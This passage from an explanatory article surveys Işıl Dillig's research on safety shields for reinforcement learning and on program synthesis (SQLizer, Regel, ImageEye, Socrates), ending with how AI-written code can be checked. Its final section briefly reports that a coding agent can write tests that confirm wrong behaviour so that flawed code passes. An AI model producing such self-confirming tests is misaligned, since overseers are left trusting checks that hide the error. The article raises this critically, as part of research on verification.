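A shield that keeps an agent safe can also stop it from making progress. In model predictive shielding, an earlier method, the agent takes an action only if a simulation shows that a backup policy, such as braking, could still bring it safely to a halt afterwards. Otherwise it brakes immediately, so a robot heading for an obstacle may stop in front of it again and again. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), which Dillig co-wrote, replaces this automatic braking with a search for a better plan. The search covers five-step plans that pass only through states where braking would still work, and picks the one with the highest reward, including the network's estimate of the reward after those five steps. The robot can then steer around the obstacle, and the network learns from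 the manoeuvre.

The new shield intervened 76% less often than the old one. In one of the hardest tasks, where a robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls, the average score rose from −0.9 to 13.0. But the method needs a perfect model of an environment with no randomness, an even stronger requirement than REVEL's worst-case model. Banerjee and colleagues ran REVEL only on the five tasks without moving obstacles, because worst-case models of moving obstacles are hard to write.

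### Shielding in larger and real systems

Systems with full safety proofs are still small. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) handle robotic tasks with up to ten state variables, and they say earlier provable methods struggle or become impractical at that size.

Researchers who give up formal guarantees can protect much more complex robots. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In simulation, the robot kept its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person, on 99.95% of walks, compared with 80% without the filter. When something pushed the robot, the figures were 85% with the filter and 22% without it, and after hard pushes it fell away from the protected area. The team also demonstrated the filter on a real robot but did not measure how often it worked.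 In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), another learned filter helped a real four-legged robot jump a 25-centimetre gap and land safely.

The humanoid learned in simulation, where a fall harms nobody. This is a sensible way to avoid dangerous trials, and it makes safe exploration less urgent for robots that people can simulate well. But safety then depends on the simulator's accuracy, much as REVEL's proofs depend on the worst-case model.

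Other researchers are trying to combine learned models with stronger guarantees. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of different outcomes from samples and builds shields that are safe with high confidence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a learned model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The agent had some safety violations early in training, before the model was accurate enough, but by the end it had none on any of ten tasks. On the largest task, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli say that such systems need better backup controllers and larger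 sets of states in which those controllers are provably safe.

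## What has Dillig said about AI, and how does her program synthesis bear on AI-written code?

Dillig has said little in public about AI outside her own research. Her most direct comments come from the undated interview with Veridise, which asked whether AI was the start of a new era, the end of humanity or something in between. She chose "somewhere in between", calling AI "both exciting and scary" and, like most new technology, a "double-edged sword". She said models like GPT can make people much more productive, but that some possible uses are "truly worrisome", such as WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to malicious hackers. She does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation, alignment or the loss of human control over AI.

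In the same interview, Dillig said that blockchain developers rely too much on outside firms to audit finished code. She wanted them to use automated tools that find vulnerabilities as they write code, though she still expected experts to audit it before release. Veridise was building such tools at the time, so she had a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument also fits her research. She said in UT Austin's *Computer Science Researcher Aims to Automate Software Development* (2022) that her overarching goal is to make it easier for people to write correct software without security vulnerabilities. When she won the Milner award, she told students that they don't have to choose between foundational work and practical impact. Koba (2025) reports in *Işıl Dillig Named 2025 ACM SIGPLAN Robin Milner Young Researcher* that she encouraged them to take risks by combining ideas "that don't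 obviously fit".

The REVEL paper, which Dillig wrote with three co-authors, contains a more specific warning. In its broader impact statement, Anderson and colleagues write that a user might wrongly believe a system is guaranteed to be safe, for example after misdescribing the environment or the safety property. Safety specifications are hard to write, so people without expertise "may feel an unwarranted sense of security". The authors also hope that proper use will bring reinforcement learning to robots and autonomous vehicles, where failures have serious consequences.

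Program synthesis has a similar problem. A synthesiser can only produce the right program if it is given an accurate description of what the user wants, and most users can't write a formal specification. Much of Dillig's work on synthesis therefore starts from ordinary English, examples or both.

### SQLizer: from an English question to a database query

SQL is the standard language for asking questions of a database. To use it, a person has to know both the language and how the database divides its information into tables. *SQLizer* (Yaghmazadeh, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which Dillig co-wrote, describes a tool whose users don't need to know either. The tool turns an English question into a sketch, which is a query with holes in it, and then searches for the best way to fill the holes.

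The paper's example is a request for the number of papers in OOPSLA 2010, a programming conference. The first sketch is:

`SELECT count(?[papers]) FROM ??[papers] WHERE ? = "OOPSLA 2010"`

Each `?` stands for an unknown column and each `??` for an unknown table. The words in square brackets are hints from the user's question. The sketch sets the query's general shape but doesn't name anything in the database, so the language component needs no training on that database.

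Types rule out many ways of filling the holes. The column for a paper's year holds integers, for instance, so it can't be compared with the text "OOPSLA 2010". But types alone rarely leave one answer. In the paper's simplified database, the table of publications has four integer columns, and three of them hold identification numbers. SQLizer therefore gives each well-typed query a confidence score, based partly on how well the names match the hints and on what the database contains. If no query scores highly enough, it finds the part of the sketch that is probably at fault and repairs it:

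1. No entry in the database reads "OOPSLA 2010", so SQLizer splits the condition in two. One column must equal "OOPSLA" and another must equal 2010.
2. No single table contains both values, so SQLizer adds a join, which links the rows of two tables through a column they share.
3. The search now finds a query with a high score. It links publications to conferences and counts those where the conference is OOPSLA and the year is 2010.

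SQLizer was tested on 455 English questions about three databases of academic papers, films and Yelp business listings. It ranked the correct query first for 78.4% of the questions and in the top five for 88.3%. It did significantly better on all three databases than NALIR, a tool whose paper won a best paper award in 2014, including on the one NALIR's developers had used to test it.

These results predate modern language models, so they provide little evidence of how accurately current tools write SQL. The failures are still instructive because a wrong query can run normally and return a believable number. More than a fifth of SQLizer's top-ranked queries were wrong, and its intended users would have trouble noticing the errors because they don't know SQL or the database's layout.

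### Regel: adding examples

One remedy is to ask for examples as well. Dillig and colleagues introduced Regel in *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (2019). It generates regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, such as all valid phone numbers. In a problem shown in lecture slides for CS3213, a software engineering course, a user wants a pattern for numbers with at most 15 digits "before comma" and at most three after it. The user also gives two strings that should match, 123456789.123 and 12345.1, and two that should not, 1234567891234567 and 123.1234. The examples make clear that the separator should be a point, although the English description says "comma". Regel generates a pattern for one to 15 digits, optionally followed by a point and one to three more digits.

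Like SQLizer, Regel first turns the English into a sketch. It then uses the examples to discard partly finished expressions, as *Neuro-Symbolic Regex Synthesis Framework via Neural Example Splitting* (2022) explains. Regel fills the remaining holes in two extreme ways:

- It first uses the most permissive pattern. Suppose a partial expression requires digits, then a comma, then something unknown. Even if the unknown part matches anything at all, the expression can't match 12345.1, which has no comma. Every way of completing it must fail.
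- It then uses the most restrictive pattern. Suppose a partial expression allows either one to 20 digits or something unknown. Even if the unknown part matches nothing, the expression accepts the 16-digit number that it should reject, so Regel can discard this one too.

This resembles abstract interpretation, because one calculation covers a whole set of possibilities. It saves time because a single check can eliminate a huge number of candidates.

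Regel did better on the paper's test problems than a leading tool that used only the English, which solved 43%, and one that used only examples, which solved 26%. Ye (2021), one of Dillig's co-authors, argues in *Multimodal Program Synthesis*, a summary of this work, that natural language is ambiguous and constrains a complex program too weakly by itself.

### How this differs from a language model that writes code

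A large language model usually writes a program directly, one token after another. This makes it much more flexible than SQLizer, which produces only a limited range of queries and depends on handwritten repair rules. But this method alone doesn't prevent the model from referring to a column that doesn't exist. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, note that AI tools often produce code that calls nonexistent functions, and that people given incorrect generated code often use it anyway.

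Early results on the value of sketches were mixed. In *Sketch-Driven Regular Expression Generation from Natural Language and Examples* (2019), Dillig and her co-authors found that a neural network that wrote sketches outperformed networks that translated English straight into a regular expression, even when the direct networks could also use examples. In *TransRegex* (2020), Li, Li and colleagues instead generated a complete expression and then repaired it to fit the examples. They reported accuracy 10% to 30% higher than the best earlier tools that combined language with examples. Today's coding agents work more like TransRegex. They write code, run it and revise it when a compiler or a test reports an error.

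Neither approach guarantees the program that the user wanted, because many programs can pass the same examples. If the examples say that 0 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 4, the program could double its input or square it, and an input of 3 would then give either 6 or 9. Passing a set of examples therefore guarantees much less than meeting a specification that covers every input. In the Regel paper, the user has to inspect several expressions that all fit the examples and supply more examples if necessary. The paper proposes a future tool that would ask the user questions instead.

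### Neurosymbolic programming

Regel and SQLizer each combine a component that interprets language with a search that follows exact rules. Regel is an example of neurosymbolic programming, which combines neural networks with programs or logical formulas that people can analyse exactly. REVEL is another example, since it combines a neural network with a symbolic shield.

Dillig shares this interest with Swarat Chaudhuri, her co-author on Charon, REVEL and SPICE. REVEL's learning method builds on PROPEL, a 2019 framework for learning policies as short programs, which Verma, Le, Yue and Chaudhuri developed without Dillig. PROPEL did not address safety, which REVEL added.

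Dillig's recent talks are mainly about program synthesis. In 2025 she gave a lecture on it at least three times, including as a keynote at PLDI. The abstract of Dillig (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, lists image editing, data extraction and robots that learn from demonstrations as applications. The abstract for her talk at FSEN, a software engineering conference in Sweden, also described work on the correctness of such programs as "paving the way for robust and reliable AI systems".

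ImageEye, a 2023 tool from her group, combines program synthesis with neural networks. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photo by hand, and ImageEye searches for a program that would make the same edit. The program might be "if an object is a face and does not match Alice, blur it". Neural networks find and compare the faces, and the program determines which ones to blur. A person can read the rule and check whether it is right, which would be very hard with a single network that edited the photo directly. The networks can still make mistakes, so a correct rule could leave a stranger's face visible.

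### Socrates: asking the user which program is right

One edited photo may fit many rules. If Alice happens to be the only smiling person in it, and the only blonde one, then "blur everyone who isn't smiling" and "blur everyone who isn't blonde" also reproduce her edit. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, present Socrates, a tool that chooses between such candidates by asking multiple-choice questions. Dillig is one of the four authors. For Alice, Socrates describes an imaginary photo of three people:

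- Alice, who is blonde and smiling but is not the leftmost person
- Person X, who is smiling and leftmost but not blonde
- Person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost

It then asks who should stay unblurred. The answer "Only Alice" fits the rule she wants. "Alice and Person X" fits the rule about smiling, and "Alice and Person Y" fits the rule about hair. A fourth option, "none of the above", covers rules such as "blur everyone except the leftmost person".

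Socrates builds each question as follows:

1. For each pair of candidate programs, it works backwards to the weakest precondition for their outputs to differ.
2. From these conditions, it builds one simple scenario that separates as many pairs as possible.
3. It groups the candidates by what they would do in that scenario, and merges the groups into at most four answers of roughly equal size.
4. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, translates the logical question into English. The user's answer eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it.

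The process repeats until all the remaining candidates behave identically. A question is most useful when even the least helpful answer eliminates many programs. If H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ the subset that fits answer i, the guaranteed share eliminated is

1 − (size of the largest Hᵢ) / (size of H)

With 100 candidates split 40, 30, 20 and 10, any answer eliminates at least 60% of them. An even split would raise that minimum to 75%. Socrates balances this percentage against the question's complexity, because an informative question is useless if nobody can understand it.

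Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks that involved reorganising tables, restructuring nested JSON data, and editing and searching for images. Socrates found the right program every time. The tools they compared it with have the user give the correct output for particular inputs. On tables and JSON, two of these tools, SampleSy and LearnSy, succeeded on 77.5% and 76.2% of tasks. On images, SmartLabel, an earlier tool from Dillig's group, succeeded on 85.5%.

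Most of these failures occurred because the example inputs didn't rule out every wrong program. The older tools stop when the remaining candidates agree on a fixed collection of inputs, then pick one at random. On the JSON tasks, this collection contained 375 inputs on average, yet both tools found the right program less than 65% of the time. Socrates reasons about conditions that cover whole classes of inputs, so it can detect differences that the collection misses. Its guarantee is limited because it analyses loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. The researchers checked the final programs by hand.

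The perfect score also depends on correct answers. In the main experiment, a program answered every question correctly, and the right program was always among the candidates. A separate study with 18 computer science students gives a better idea of real use. They answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, against 64.1% when they had to supply the outputs themselves, and both formats took about the same time. A single wrong answer can eliminate the program the user wanted, and Socrates needed an average of four to six questions per task. If mistakes are independent, someone who is right 88.5% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly only 61% of the time, and someone who is right 64.1% of the time would do so only 17% of the time.

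GPT-4o could cause the same problem, because nothing formally checks its translations. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible, since the questions use a small, fixed vocabulary. That is plausible, but a bad translation could lead Socrates to the wrong program, whereas a flaw in Charon's learned verification policy could only waste time.

In some experiments a language-model agent generated the candidates, and the authors suggest that questions like these could make AI-written code more reliable. Extending the method to large applications would be difficult. Socrates needs a set of candidate programs, an analysis that can compare them, and a vocabulary for describing what they do. It was tested on small programs, and the average number of starting candidates ranged from 50 to 1,100, depending on the type of task.

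### Who checks AI-written code?

The need for such methods has grown as AI has taken over more programming. In February 2026 the Computing Community Consortium, which organises discussions of research priorities in American computer science, held a workshop on trustworthy AI-written software. Dillig attended but did not write the workshop report, *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Code* cites 2025 surveys in which between 83.5% and 90% of developers used AI in their work.

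Burns and colleagues argue that AI now produces code faster than people can review it. Reviewers get tired and trust the AI too much, so they miss subtle faults, some of which have already led to security breaches. Letting AI write the tests doesn't necessarily help, because an agent can write many tests that confirm the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent misreads the request in the Regel example as allowing 18 digits before the point instead of 15. It could write a program and a test that both allow 18, and the test would pass.

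The report recommends two lines of research close to Dillig's. One is AI that asks users what they want and brings out hidden assumptions, as Socrates does on a small scale. The other is AI that writes a formal specification along with the code, so that automated solvers can check the code against the specification and send any failures back for correction. People would then no longer have to review every line.

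Brun and colleagues propose a similar combination and think it could exist within five to ten years. Proofs about software have so far taken a lot of work. CompCert, a compiler that Airbus uses for aircraft control systems, needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code. Brun and colleagues expect language models to do much of this work, which would remove one of the main reasons so few developers use formal methods.

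Someone must still supply the right specification, and even sorting a list is easy to specify wrongly. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. For a large system, Brun and colleagues acknowledge, a complete specification can be longer than the code and almost as hard to check. If an AI writes the specification too, it may repeat the misunderstanding that made the program wrong, and the proof will succeed despite the error.

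This objection is strong against any promise of fully automatic correctness, but specifications are still useful. The one for sorting fits in a sentence and applies equally to a simple program and a long, heavily optimised one, so a person can check it once and have a verifier check the code against it. Some useful properties can also be specified without knowing what the user wants. Almost every program should avoid crashing and reading or writing memory outside its proper bounds. Automated tools can look for such errors in any amount of AI-written code, but they would not detect that a database query counts papers from the wrong conference.
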